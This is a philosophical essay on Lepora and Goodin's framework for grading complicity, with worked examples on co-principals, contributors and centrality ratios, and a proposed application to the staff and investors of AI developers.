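# Grading Degrees of Complicity: Lepora and Goodin's Framework and Its Application to Work at AI Developers

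## What Lepora and Goodin set out to grade

Complicity is involvement in a wrong that someone else commits. Criminal lawyers use the notion to decide which of an offender's helpers are themselves guilty. Outside the courts, people apply the word far more loosely, for example to taxpayers whose government fights an illegal war or to companies whose suppliers abuse human rights. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) tried to make this looser use precise. They classify the ways a person can be involved in someone else's wrongdoing, identify what makes some worse than others, and offer a formula for how much blame each deserves.

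The problem that prompted the book came from Chiara Lepora's work as a doctor. As Lepora and Goodin tell it, she had just finished a medical information session in a very poor country, in a conflict where fighters used rape as a military strategy, when a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. She was sure that he had a duty not to rape, and fairly sure that he should use condoms all the time, but she was unsure of the answer to the question he had actually asked. A victim suffers less if the rape does not also leave her with an infection or an unwanted pregnancy, but the case raises the question of whether saying yes made Lepora complicit. She wondered whether she should have lied about how well condoms work, in the hope of deterring him, and whether silence would have been any better for her, for him or for the people he might go on to attack.

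Lepora is an Italian doctor who has worked across Africa and the Middle East for Médecins Sans Frontières, the humanitarian medical organisation. She also wrote the tutorial behind the software that two United Nations agencies use to teach the clinical care of rape victims in emergencies. Robert Goodin is an American political philosopher at the Australian National University. Both held bioethics fellowships at the US National Institutes of Health in 2009–2010. Their journal article *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (Lepora and Goodin, 2011), published that August, separated cooperation, collaboration and collusion from connivance and condoning, and used the distinctions to judge aid organisations in camps run by perpetrators of the 1994 genocide. *The Tortured Patient* (Lepora and Millum, 2011), published a few months earlier, discussed doctors whom torturers ask to treat their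 prisoners. The two cases became the seventh and eighth chapters of the book. The general framework comes before them, in one chapter on compromise and four on complicity.

### Four questions

Lepora and Goodin take their basic terms from the law. The person who commits the wrong is the principal, and the wrong is the principal wrongdoing. A secondary agent is someone who is involved without taking a direct part, a member of what they call the "support squad". In the soldier's case, any rape he commits is the principal wrongdoing, he is the principal, and Lepora is at most a secondary agent. Lepora and Goodin then ask four questions about the secondary agent's act, in a fixed order.

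An act can count as complicity only if it contributes causally to the wrong, or could. Lepora and Goodin's 2017 précis of the book describes the method as diagnosis by exclusion. They first set aside co-principals, whose acts are part of the wrong itself and who therefore do more than become complicit, and then people whose conduct is causally inert. By this test, Lepora's answer to the soldier is a candidate for complicity only if it could make a rape more likely or easier, for instance by removing a fear of disease that might have held him back. The subject of their conversation does not settle the matter. *The Tortured Patient* draws the line elsewhere. Lepora and Millum imagine a man called Victor who joins a neo-Nazi party but does nothing to assist its violence, and they allow that he may still be complicit because his membership signals that he shares the party's goals. Under Lepora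 and Goodin's definition, he is complicit only if his joining could contribute to the violence.

Responsibility comes next. Some people contribute to a wrong without being answerable for it. Whether a contributor is answerable depends mostly on what they knew or should have known.

How bad an act of complicity is depends chiefly on how bad the principal wrongdoing was and how much the act contributed to it. The formula later combines these with the other factors to give an amount of *pro tanto* blame. *Pro tanto* is Latin for "to that extent", and pro tanto blame attaches to an act for one feature of it, even if the act is right overall.

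To decide whether a complicit act was nonetheless the right thing to do, the agent compares how bad it was with how bad the alternatives would have been. Lepora could instead have lied or stayed silent. If both would have left victims worse off, answering "yes" may have been right even if it also carried some blame.

Lepora and Goodin keep the third answer separate from the fourth because an overall total doesn't show how much good and bad went into it. An act that does 4 units of good and 2 of bad comes out at +2, and so does an act that does 1,002 units of good and 1,000 of bad, but the two situations differ in what Lepora and Goodin call "moral gravity". The separation also limits what a ranking by pro tanto blame can establish, since two people may carry equal amounts of it even if one did the best thing open to her and the other could easily have avoided the act.

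### The minimum threshold

Lepora and Goodin set the bar for responsibility low, and deliberately. A person meets it when three things hold together:

- the contribution was neither involuntary nor accidental;
- the person knew that the act contributed, or was culpably ignorant of it;
- the person knew that the other's act was wrong, or was culpably ignorant of that.

If any one of these conditions fails, pro tanto blame for complicity is zero, however large the contribution. Lepora and Goodin hold people at fault for not knowing what they could have found out, provided it was worth the time and effort to do so. Looking away is therefore no defence, but nobody is at fault for missing something that no inquiry would have revealed.

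Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the same three conditions to fertility clinics. Their example is a doctor whose clinic advertises "add-ons", extra procedures with little or no good evidence behind them, and whose board urges doctors to use them routinely. If she offers add-ons, they conclude that she is complicit, because she knows what the clinic is doing and supplies something it needs, since most add-ons require a doctor. A colleague who knows about the practice and says nothing, but never uses add-ons, makes no causal contribution, and they call that acquiescence. A doctor from whom a company has hidden unfavourable results does not meet the knowledge conditions. They classify a doctor who never learned what anyone in her job ought to know separately, as wilfully ignorant. That seems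 too lenient under Lepora and Goodin's own conditions, because once she offers the procedure, culpable ignorance counts the same as knowledge.

Lepora and Goodin do not require a complicit person to share the wrongdoer's aims, and this is the most disputed part of their threshold. The philosopher Christopher Kutz treats an intention to participate as the criterion for taking part in a joint action and being complicit in it. Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz conflates participating with contributing. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop, and a country can lend warships to a belligerent without entering the war. Their view still gives intention a role, though its opponents sometimes suppose otherwise. A donor who signs a cheque intends to sign it. The two sides disagree about whether she must also want the recipient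 to cash it, buy weapons and kill people, or whether foreseeing this is enough.

Lepora and Goodin offer a further argument to readers who think that intentions are what count morally. Suppose a woman hands Sam a match, knowing that he will use it to kill. She may intend only to give him the match, but she is knowingly helping to carry out his intention, so she cannot wholly separate it from her own.

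I don't expect this to persuade a committed opponent, who can admit that her act is tainted and still reserve the word "complicit" for something worse.

The drafters of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template for US criminal statutes, regarded the choice between purpose and knowledge as open. Philippe Calain, in *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise'* (2017), calls Lepora and Goodin's omission of shared purpose perhaps controversial but convincing. French (2016), in *Complicity*, raises a more basic worry about using complicity to hold one agent morally accountable for what another does. The threshold partly addresses this worry, because the secondary agent answers for her own voluntary and informed act. But how much blame she bears still depends on a wrong that someone else chooses to commit.

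The low bar is easier to accept because little follows from meeting it. An agent who meets it has, in Lepora and Goodin's phrase, "a case to answer", and she may have an adequate answer. According to Hugo Slim's review of the book (2013), they hope that people who recognise early that they need to justify themselves will be less likely to drift into something worse. But the label "complicit" alone conveys very little, since a great many suppliers, employees and lenders knowingly help someone who does wrong, and the main question is how much.

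### Judging by what people could foresee

Lepora and Goodin assess a contribution from the standpoint of the moment when the agent acts. They reason that morality has to guide people before they act, so a later judge may hold against them only what they could and should have expected at the time. Their example is a back-up assassin who is there in case the first assassin's gun jams. The gun works and the first shot kills, so the back-up turns out to have made no difference. She still contributed, because her shot would have been decisive in a course of events that was a real possibility.

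Lepora and Goodin hold that someone can be to blame for helping with a wrong that never takes place. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells poison to a would-be murderer bears pro tanto blame even if the murderer loses his nerve. By the same rule, people whose help did great harm can be blameless. Lepora and Goodin say that aid organisations would have done no wrong in providing food to the Rwandan camps if they had had no way of knowing it would strengthen the militias there.

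If the murder never happens, the shopkeeper's blame has no actual wrong to derive from, which is awkward for the framework, and many people would judge him more harshly if the victim had died. The framework is perhaps best read as grading contributions to the risk of a wrong. Lepora and Goodin would give up little by accepting this reading, since advice to someone who has yet to act can only concern risks. The matter remained under discussion after the book appeared. Prospective and retrospective assessment is among the listed topics of Lepora and Goodin's 2016 reply to Peter French and Steven Ratner.

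### A matter of degree, and sometimes right

Slim, a specialist in humanitarian ethics at Oxford, writes that Lepora and Goodin see complicity as "inherently scalar and not always wrong", where "scalar" means that it comes in degrees. He gives the example of Oskar Schindler, whose story Lepora and Millum tell at more length. Schindler acquired a bankrupt Polish factory after the German invasion of 1939, made friends in the SS and supplied the war effort with his products. His standing with the regime also let him hire and keep Jewish workers, more than 1,200 of whom he saved from deportation and death. Lepora and Millum have no doubt that he was complicit and little doubt that he did right, on the common assumption that the lives he saved outweighed the help he gave. They think he would have been mistaken to avoid complicity.

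Slim expects some readers to find this too liberal or too focused on results, especially those who would refuse all dealings with certain regimes or industries. Henry Shue, in *Complicity and torture* (2017), accepts a narrower version of the thesis, that complicity can be right when the contributor does not share the wrongful purpose and can reasonably expect their involvement to reduce the victims' suffering. Lepora's answer to the soldier and Schindler's treatment of his workers both fit that description. Lepora and Goodin allow more. They think a contribution might be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good, whoever benefits. Someone who took wages from a wrongdoer in order to fund a hospital elsewhere could appeal to their version but not to Shue's.

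The four questions can also be asked outside war zones, and companies that develop advanced AI are a hard test for them. Capabilities researchers there make the models more able, while safety staff try to make them less dangerous. Infrastructure engineers build or run the computing systems that train and serve the models, and investors provide the money. Suppose that developing such systems is wrong, which many of these people deny. How would Lepora and Goodin's framework rank the four groups by complicity, and is that ranking defensible? Lepora and Goodin judge acts by what people could foresee, so the ranking doesn't depend on whether the harms that critics fear have already happened. It does depend on supposing that the development is wrong, because without a principal wrongdoing the four groups have nothing to be complicit in.

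## Co-principals, contributors and people who contribute nothing

Lepora and Goodin identify complicity by exclusion, sorting people connected with a wrong into three classes. Co-principals commit the wrong, contributors causally help someone else commit it or could be expected to, and non-contributors are associated with the wrongdoer but could make no causal difference. Only contributors can be complicit.

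Lepora and Goodin hold each co-principal fully responsible for the wrong. They compare co-principals to business partners, each of whom is liable for all of the firm's debts. A contributor's blame comes in degrees and may be slight. A non-contributor is not to blame for complicity but may be to blame for something else, such as cowardice.

### Ten forms of involvement

Lepora and Goodin distinguish ten forms of involvement within these classes. Most have everyday names that people use more or less interchangeably, but the book gives each a narrower meaning. In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Lawford-Smith goes through all ten to decide whether people who buy sweatshop clothing are complicit in how factories treat their workers. An online summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, arranges the ten forms by class. The table applies the definitions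 to a single bank robbery.

| Form | What it involves | In a bank robbery | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint wrongdoing | The parties share one plan and do identical things | Two robbers plan the raid together and do exactly the same things throughout | Co-principal |
| Co-operation | The parties share a plan and carry out different parts of it | One robber holds the gun and another drives the car | Co-principal |
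| Conspiracy | The parties agree to commit the wrong, and the agreement is itself a wrong | Several people settle on the bank, the day and the method | Co-principal in the conspiracy |
| Collusion | Co-operation that the parties conceal | The bank's manager secretly plans the raid with the gang, lets them in and poses as a victim | Co-principal |
| Collaboration | Accepting the wrongdoer's plan and acting on it, without necessarily adopting it as one's own | A teller opens the vault on the robbers' orders | Contributor |
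| Complicity simpliciter | Knowingly contributing in a way that fits none of the more specific labels | A shopkeeper sells the gang masks, knowing what they are for | Contributor |
| Connivance | Deliberately overlooking the wrong or tacitly consenting to it | A guard sees the gang studying the bank and looks away | Contributor if it helps the wrong along, otherwise non-contributor |
| Condoning | Forgiving or pardoning the wrong | A father forgives his son for an earlier raid | Contributor if it helps the wrong along, otherwise non-contributor |
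| Consorting | Habitually keeping company with wrongdoers | A friend spends most evenings with the gang | Contributor if it helps the wrong along, otherwise non-contributor |
| Contiguity | Staying close to a wrongdoer in a way that shows bad character or looks like assent | A lodger stays on in the house where the gang lives | Contributor if it helps the wrong along, otherwise non-contributor |

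Full joint wrongdoing is a limiting case, and Lepora and Goodin think no real case fits it. Collaboration is a more specific kind of complicity simpliciter. A teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is a collaborator, but this harsh-sounding label only describes what he did. Because the robbers coerced him, he isn't responsible for it and bears no blame. Complicity simpliciter covers the remaining contributions, including encouraging a wrong, making it easier and giving someone a reason to commit it. Lepora and Goodin's example is a "fence" who stands ready to sell a stolen painting that the thief would not have taken without the prospect of a buyer.

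Connivance and the three forms below it in the table often have no effect, but a conniver can be either a contributor or a non-contributor. Lepora and Goodin describe a policeman who ignores a theft because the thief is his brother. If the brother steals because he counts on being left alone, the policeman is a contributor, since his connivance helps the theft along. If the brother knows nothing of the policeman's attitude, and nothing the policeman could do would prevent this theft or a later one, the policeman is a non-contributor. Someone who keeps company with criminals can also be either. Forgiving a wrong after it happens can't help to cause it, though it may encourage the next one.

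Lawford-Smith's shoppers are harder to classify, but ordinary shoppers turn out to be contributors. She considers whether consumers are instead the principals, who demand cheap goods without caring how they are made, with companies complicit because they meet that demand. She rejects this because consumers as a body cannot make decisions, so they lack control over what they jointly cause. For the same reason, they cannot conspire, co-operate or collude with a company. A single shopper usually matters too little for a company to plan anything with her, although Lawford-Smith makes an exception for the few buyers of haute couture, who may influence the people who design and produce their clothes. Over many purchases, ordinary shoppers can expect to be guilty of complicity simpliciter, and some also connive in or condone the injustice.

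Lawford-Smith uses "connivance" more loosely than Lepora and Goodin do. She argues that someone who buys a sweatshop T-shirt may connive in the injustice of its production as well as in the future injustice that demand encourages. The purchase can't have helped to cause the injustice of production, which was already over. In their précis, Lepora and Goodin allow that some ways of wilfully overlooking a wrong have no causal effect, and these fall short of complicity. By their test, only the connivance in future injustice would count as complicity.

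*Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* challenges the causal requirement more directly. In one of its cases, Benedict sits on the board of a corporation that he knows is doing serious wrong, and he says nothing to his fellow directors, regulators or the press. He seems complicit even if his silence makes no difference. On the paper's account, he had a duty to speak up as part of what people owe to one another's moral deliberation, and failing in that duty is enough to make him complicit. Lepora and Goodin can accommodate many such cases, because they judge conduct by what it could be expected to do, and a director who objects has some chance of changing the outcome. But if it was clear in advance that nobody would listen, they would have to say that Benedict failed in a duty but was not complicit. He could still be blamed, so the disagreement is partly about the word "complicit", but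 their conclusion conflicts with what protesters mean by "Silence is complicity".

### Part of the wrong or a cause of it

A co-principal's act is part of the wrong itself, while a contributor's act is only among its causes. In *Grading Engagement with Wrongdoing*, the book's fourth chapter, Lepora and Goodin call an act constitutive of a wrong when the wrong consists of that act, perhaps together with others. To apply the test, one lists the acts that make up the wrong and checks whether the act in question is among them. The result does not depend on how badly the wrongdoer needed the help. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin may be indispensable, but is still a contributor because the smuggling is not part of the killing.

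*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* classes the people with the guns, the lookout and the getaway driver in a bank robbery as co-principals. Each has adopted the plan as their own and does one of the jobs that make up the robbery. The driver is a co-principal even without entering the bank, because getting away with the money is part of the robbery.

A planner who drops out before the day of the robbery is harder to classify, because there are two wrongs. The planner is a co-principal in the conspiracy, which consists of the agreement. The planner is also a contributor to the robbery, because the gang used the plan, though the planner did not help carry it out. The labels therefore describe a person's relation to a particular wrong, and one person can have several at once.

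Kutz opens *Acting together* (2000) with a robbery that several people are connected to in different ways. Two partners plan to rob a bank. One recruits a driver, who knows there will be a robbery but not that the target is a bank. The other buys a shotgun from a dealer who should have checked the buyer's police record but didn't. During the robbery, someone kills a guard. Kutz asks who "they" are when a prosecutor says that they robbed the bank, that they conspired to rob it and that they killed the guard. On Lepora and Goodin's test, the driving is part of the robbery but not of the killing. The driver is also hard to count as a co-principal in the conspiracy, because he did not agree to rob a bank. The gun sale is part of neither the robbery nor the killing. It is only a cause of the robbery, though the dealer may still be answerable because his ignorance was his own fault.

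*Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* classifies the getaway driver differently from Lepora and Goodin. It treats its driver, Betsy, as a standard example of a secondary agent who is complicit in a robbery that Adam commits. The difference is partly one of vocabulary, since the paper follows criminal lawyers' usage, but the two classifications also fit different descriptions of the wrong. If the wrong is threatening the staff and taking the money, only Adam does it, but if it is the whole robbery, including the escape, Betsy carries out part of it.

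"Accomplice" is a legal term, not one of Lepora and Goodin's ten forms, though people sometimes mistake it for a separate class between principals and bystanders. Saba Bazargan-Forward explains in the handbook chapter *Complicity* (2017) that an accomplice in Anglo-American law is someone who intentionally aids or encourages another person's crime, and that the law treats the accomplice much as if they had committed it. Someone a court would call an accomplice might be either a co-principal or a contributor in Lepora and Goodin's scheme.

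One of Bazargan-Forward's examples is a clear case of a contributor. A passer-by with a grudge against a bank notices that robbers are inside and that a patrol car is approaching. She pretends to need help, the police stop for her, and the robbers escape without knowing about her. The law can treat her as an accomplice. She wants the robbery to succeed, and it might have failed without her, but distracting the police is not part of the robbery itself and she shares no plan with anyone.

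### The bombing of Dresden

Allied bombers attacked the German city of Dresden in February 1945 and set off a firestorm. Lepora and Goodin cite hundreds of planes and 35,000 deaths. They observe that in most raids each pilot's bombs make the outcome a little worse, because some of the victims would have survived the other pilots' bombs. The attack on Dresden was so large that the result might have been the same if any one pilot had been ill that day. They say the pilots' actions together "caused" the firestorm, which was the outcome, and also "constituted" the firebombing, which was the wrongful act.

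The same pilot is therefore a co-principal who bears full responsibility if the wrong is the firebombing, but one of hundreds of contributors if the wrong is the firestorm. Lepora and Goodin choose the firebombing, which makes sense because a wrong is something people do, and a firestorm is a result of what they do. Treating the bombing as the wrong also stops each pilot from using the size of the fleet as an excuse.

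This doesn't settle everything, because people can describe the same wrongful act more narrowly or more broadly. If the wrong is dropping incendiary bombs on a city, a mechanic who fuels the planes contributes to it. But if the wrong is mounting the raid, fuelling the planes is part of it, and he becomes a co-principal with full responsibility, although he has done nothing different. It may help to describe the wrong as what the wrongdoers did to their victims. On that description, the crews who dropped bombs on the people of Dresden were co-principals, and the mechanic was a contributor. This still leaves doubtful cases, including the getaway driver.

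*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* raises the same difficulty with its examples of technical work. It classes consultants who customise and install a biometric database, so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people, as co-operating co-principals. A researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm is a contributor to the harm that follows, and may not be to blame for it. Calling the consultants co-principals is plausible if the wrong is setting up the tracking system, but much less plausible if the wrong is what the regime does to the people it finds. Who counts as a co-principal at an AI developer will likewise depend on what the wrong is taken to be.

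How much a doubtful classification matters depends on how far co-principals and contributors differ morally. In the book's sixth chapter, *Assessing Acts of Complicity*, Lepora and Goodin hold that committing a wrong is worse than contributing to it, other things being equal. Bazargan-Forward doubts that the difference is large when the contributor intends the wrong to happen. If one person pays another to tell a lie, only the second person lies, but paying for the lie is morally tantamount to telling it. Bazargan-Forward does accept that the person who pays may act less wrongly in one respect, because paying for a lie is less likely to result in one than telling it oneself. A doubtful classification may therefore matter little for contributors who fully intend the wrong, but it matters more for someone like the mechanic, who may not have wanted the city to burn.

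### Kutz's rival view

Kutz built his theory of complicity around the bombing of Dresden and reached a different conclusion about what ties each person to the result. He drew on testimony from people involved in the raid, who felt accountable for what they had done together without working out what difference each had made. Under his Complicity Principle, a person who intentionally participates in a wrong that others do, or a harm they cause, is accountable for it, in his words, "independently of the actual difference I make". A person participates intentionally by acting with the aim of contributing to a collective end, as a bomber does when he drops his bombs as his part of the raid.

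Under this principle, nobody has to choose between the firestorm and the firebombing. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), Kutz ascribes the collective act to each bomber and treats all of them as implicated in the firestorm. That is an advantage over Lepora and Goodin's test. The bombers need not be equally guilty, because a participatory intention only makes a person accountable in some form. The blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that the crews might owe the event regret, memory and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany, in a way that someone at home in Iowa does not.

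Lepora and Goodin object that contributing is not the same as participating, as in their example of the donor to the Boy Scouts. The fifth chapter, *Responsibility for Complicity*, describes contributors as acting "from the outside" and participants as acting "from the inside". Lepora and Goodin also imagine a wife who asks a doctor for pills to keep her husband asleep while she sees her lover. In one version the doctor is the lover. In another he is a stranger who wants to carry out unethical research, so he and the wife share a means but no purpose. In a third he does it for a large sum of money, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another. Lepora and Goodin think this third doctor is clearly complicit if she could not get the pills without him, even though his purpose has nothing in common with hers.

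The third doctor is a good counterexample to the idea that all complicity requires a participatory intention, but it is less clear that Kutz holds that idea. In summarising his fourth chapter, Kutz explains that he deals with such cases in a later chapter as facilitation, in which one person helps another to do wrong without intending to promote the wrong. So he does recognise contributors from the outside, and the remaining disagreement is whether they belong under the same principle as the bomber.

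Lawson (2013) takes a position in between, widening Kutz's principle from intentional to knowing participation. On this view, people are to blame for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it, whether or not they contribute causally. Lawson thus agrees with Lepora and Goodin that knowledge can be enough to meet the mental requirement, but drops their causal requirement.

Lawford-Smith raises another objection to Kutz's principle. She imagines Manu, who knows that his workmates want to play rugby in the park that afternoon. He finds some people setting up a picnic in the middle of the pitch and politely asks them to move so that the game can go ahead. He intends to contribute to the game, so on Kutz's view he is implicated in it, which seems reasonable. But Lawford-Smith finds passages in which Kutz also appears to hold the group accountable for what each participant does in its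 service. In her second version, Manu shouts at the picnickers, kicks their plates and spits in their salad, and it is hard to believe that the rugby players are accountable for that.

She argues that the same problem does not arise at Dresden, because the individual bombings together make up the collective end, whereas clearing the pitch is only a precondition of the game. Her objection therefore relies on the distinction between constituting and causing that Lepora and Goodin use to define their classes.

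The rugby case is a convincing objection to the two-way version of the principle but a less convincing one to Kutz's view as a whole. Lawford-Smith acknowledges that one could keep the link from Manu to the game and drop the link from the game to Manu. A defender of Kutz could also reply that Manu isn't a member of the group, since the players have formed no intention that includes him. Lepora and Goodin need neither repair because, in their terms, Manu contributes to what the players do, but nothing he does on the way makes them contributors to his bad behaviour.

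### Answering for what someone else does

French worries about holding one agent accountable for what another does. He starts from criminal law, where lawyers normally look for a guilty act and a guilty mind in the same person. In a case of complicity, the helper's act is not the crime, and her state of mind may be unlike the criminal's. French thinks these difficulties carry over when complicity becomes a moral concept. He also argues that causing part of a harm isn't enough to make someone morally responsible for it, and that a contributor often can't predict an outcome that depends on other people's choices.

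Lepora and Goodin can agree that causing harm is not enough, since their threshold for responsibility requires more. Bazargan-Forward's comparison of two attempts at murder suggests an answer to the problem of predicting what others will do. In one, a man asks a friend to kill his enemy and estimates a 60 per cent chance that the friend will do it. In the other, he builds a machine that has a 60 per cent chance of killing the enemy. Bazargan-Forward argues that if both attempts succeed, the man is liable on the same basis, because each time he has culpably done something that causes a death, even though one death came about through another person's decision. If he is right, the contributor is responsible for her own act and for the risk she took with it, and French's objection is much weaker.

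This objection has more force against Lepora and Goodin's treatment of co-principals. In the précis, each co-principal bears full responsibility for the outcomes of the joint wrong. Suppose a getaway driver agreed to a robbery without violence and one of the gunmen shot a guard dead. If the death counts as an outcome of the robbery, the driver is fully responsible for it. The comparison with business partners is weakest here, because partners know when they join a firm that they are taking on its debts. Lepora and Goodin could reply that the shooting was a separate wrong, as it was for the driver in Kutz's robbery, but then the driver's responsibility again depends on how one divides up the events.

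Bazargan-Forward's answer to worries like French's also has a limit. In one example, a villain collects money from hundreds of criminals to hire an assassin and receives far more than the job costs, so no single donation is necessary. Bazargan-Forward thinks that causal accounts have trouble explaining why any one donor is liable for the murder, and proposes that people can be liable for what someone does at their behest, whether or not they caused it. Lepora and Goodin would keep the causal account and ask whether, when the donor paid, there was a real possibility that the assassin's fee would depend on that one donation.

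## Centrality: how much depends on one contribution

Centrality is Lepora and Goodin's measure of how much of a wrong depends on one contribution. For a donor to the assassin's fee, it includes both the chance that raising the fee would depend on her donation and how much the donation would then have added.

Lepora and Goodin begin with a coarser distinction, essentiality. A contribution is definitely essential if every way of carrying out the wrong requires it. A smuggler who gets a rifle past security makes a definitely essential contribution if the assassin has no other way to get a weapon inside. A contribution is potentially essential if only some ways of carrying out the wrong require it. The standard example is the back-up assassin, whose shot is needed only if the first gun jams. In their chapter on the Rwandan camps, they also describe "necessarily inessential" acts, which would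 make no difference however events unfolded. One such act is sitting at home silently hoping that the assassin succeeds. A sympathiser who does only this contributes nothing to the killing, so she can't be complicit in it.

An act that is part of the wrong itself also counts as definitely essential, even if the other wrongdoers could have managed without it. Assassins and marksmen are normally co-principals, who are fully responsible however small each shot's causal role. The numbers below use their shots to illustrate the measure, but only a contributor's blame depends on centrality.

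### The ratio

Calling a contribution "potentially essential" reveals little about it. The label fits the back-up to a gun that jams every other time, and it also fits the back-up to a gun that jams once in a million. Lepora and Goodin therefore weight each way the wrong might come about by its probability, and ask what share of the total needs the act:

centrality = probability of the paths to the wrong on which the act is necessary ÷ probability of all paths to the wrong

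The result lies between 0, for an act that is never necessary, and 1, for one that always is.

Lepora and Goodin describe a firing squad of four marksmen whose bullets reach the victim's heart at the same moment. They give no probabilities, so this example assumes that each gun fails one time in ten, independently of the others. The victim dies unless all four guns fail, so the probability of death is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999. One marksman's shot is necessary only if his gun works and the other three fail, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009. His centrality is 0.0009 ÷ 0.9999, or about 0.0009.

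Suppose that eleven people vote on a wrongful proposal by majority rule, and each is equally likely to vote either way. The proposal passes in 1,024 of the 2,048 possible voting patterns. One member's vote in favour is necessary when the other ten split evenly, which happens in 252 patterns. Her centrality is 252 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.25.

That figure is calculated with her vote still open, so the 1,024 patterns include some in which the proposal passes over her opposition. If she has already decided to vote in favour, only 638 patterns remain, and her centrality rises to about 0.39. The definition does not specify which total to use. Counting every way in which the wrong might happen gives 0.25, but someone who wants to know what her vote in favour would contribute could reasonably prefer 0.39.

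In the simplest example, a dealer sells a rifle to a man who he knows plans to kill someone and who will certainly do so once armed. If the dealer had refused, another dealer would have made the sale with probability 0.95. The killing depends on his sale in the remaining 5% of cases, so his centrality is 0.05.

The ratio can give odd results even with two people. Suppose the first assassin and the back-up each have a gun that works nine times in ten, so the target dies with probability 0.99. The first assassin's shot is necessary only if her gun works and the back-up's would have failed. The back-up's shot is necessary only if the first gun fails and the back-up's works. Each case has a probability of 0.09, so both women have a centrality of about 0.09, although the first assassin is ten times as likely to be the one who kills.

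Lepora and Goodin say that centrality also depends on the size of the contribution. Size matters most when a wrong can be larger or smaller. A pilot in an ordinary air raid is almost sure to make the outcome worse, and the main question is by how much. The book gives no rule for combining size with probability. Multiplying them is the obvious choice, and it would treat someone who is certain to add one death the same as someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of adding a hundred.

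Because centrality is a share, it does not reflect how likely the wrong is overall. Two smugglers may each be the only possible source of a rifle. If one supplies a man who has a 90 per cent chance of going through with the killing and the other supplies a man who has a 1 per cent chance, both smugglers have a centrality of 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a measure that keeps the difference. It is the probability of the bad outcome if the agent acts, minus its probability if she does something else that is open to her. They reduce the result if the alternative would have required a great sacrifice, so a man who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life is hardly to blame for Tom's death. Without that reduction, the marksman scores 0.0009, the voter 0.25 and the dealer 0.05, the same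 figures as before, but the smugglers score 0.9 and 0.01. That seems the better answer for a framework that grades contributions to the risk of a wrong, though Lepora and Goodin recover some of the difference under the separate heading of proximity, which covers the choices and chance events still to come.

### "Someone else would have done it"

The dealer's score is low because other dealers are willing to sell. In a review of Gregory Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer discusses nearly the same case and observes that the sale clearly makes a difference to the killing in one sense but not in another. The reviewer adds the case of someone who advises the assassin on where to shoot from, though the assassin would have found a good enough spot unaided. Centrality covers only the second sense, in which the dealer and the adviser make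 little difference.

Suppose that each rival dealer is as likely to refuse the killer as to serve him. The dealer's centrality is then 0.5 with one rival in town, about 0.03 with five, and about 0.001 with ten, even though he sells the same rifle to the same man, knowing the same things. A dealer in a thoroughly corrupt trade is therefore less to blame by this measure than the one corrupt dealer in an honest trade, purely because of what other people were prepared to do. Few people would accept "If I hadn't sold it, someone else would have" from him as an excuse, but under this ratio it reduces his blame. An AI researcher who expects a colleague or a rival firm to do the same work could use the same excuse.

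Lepora and Goodin can soften this result in several ways. A centrality of 0.05 isn't zero, so the dealer is still complicit, and centrality is only one of the scores that make up the size of his contribution. The badness of the wrong counts separately, and a small part in a murder may well be worse than a large part in a theft. The 0.95 also has to be what the dealer should have expected, and a dealer who wants the sale has a motive to overestimate how readily his competitors would make it. These replies still don't explain why his competitors' lack of scruple should count in his favour at all.

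The framework may go wrong by counting one fact twice. What would have happened if the dealer had refused plainly bears on whether the sale was right overall, which Lepora and Goodin judge separately from blame. If another dealer would almost certainly have armed the killer, refusing would have done very little for the victim. The framework also lets this fact reduce the dealer's pro tanto blame. A defender could reply that contributing simply means making a difference, so a sale that changes little is a small contribution whether we are judging blame or the overall decision. But then blame and the case for refusing shrink together, and the framework loses much of its ability to describe someone who does an ugly job that would have been done anyway.

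A related problem is that the scores of a group's members can add up to far less than the group's own score. If none of the four marksmen fires, the victim lives, so the squad is definitely essential and has a centrality of 1, but its members' scores total 0.0036. Similarly, the town's dealers can together decide whether the killer gets a rifle, even though each can truthfully say that very little depended on him.

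Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own measure has this problem. In their example, the fish stocks will collapse if more than a couple of fishermen overfish. Every fisherman expects the others to overfish, and all of them do. Since each can say that his own restraint would have changed almost nothing, each may have a degree of blame far below the 1/*N* that one might expect for *N* fishermen with similar catches. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this "somewhat disconcerting". Treated as a single agent, the fishermen have a degree of blame close to 1, because together they could have saved the stocks. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the question of how to divide that blame among the fishermen for further research.

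Better decision procedures would not remove the problem. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that when two agents make a decision, the only way to avoid diffusing responsibility is to let one of them dictate it. With more than two, the group has to elect one member to decide alone. The theorem implies only that sharing a decision involves some sharing of responsibility, not that each member of a larger group bears almost no blame.

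Lepora and Goodin largely avoid this problem for people who carry out a joint plan, since each co-principal bears full responsibility, but the dealers have no joint plan. If the dealers count as knowing participants in a collective wrong, applying Lawson's principle would keep their blame from shrinking to nothing, but it would mean dropping the causal requirement that Lepora and Goodin's whole classification depends on.

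### Other ways of dividing up a cause

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers a measure that shrinks more slowly. An act's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five of the other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. At 1,001 to 0 it is 1/501. At 6 to 5 every winning vote is already decisive, so each of the six voters has a degree of 1.

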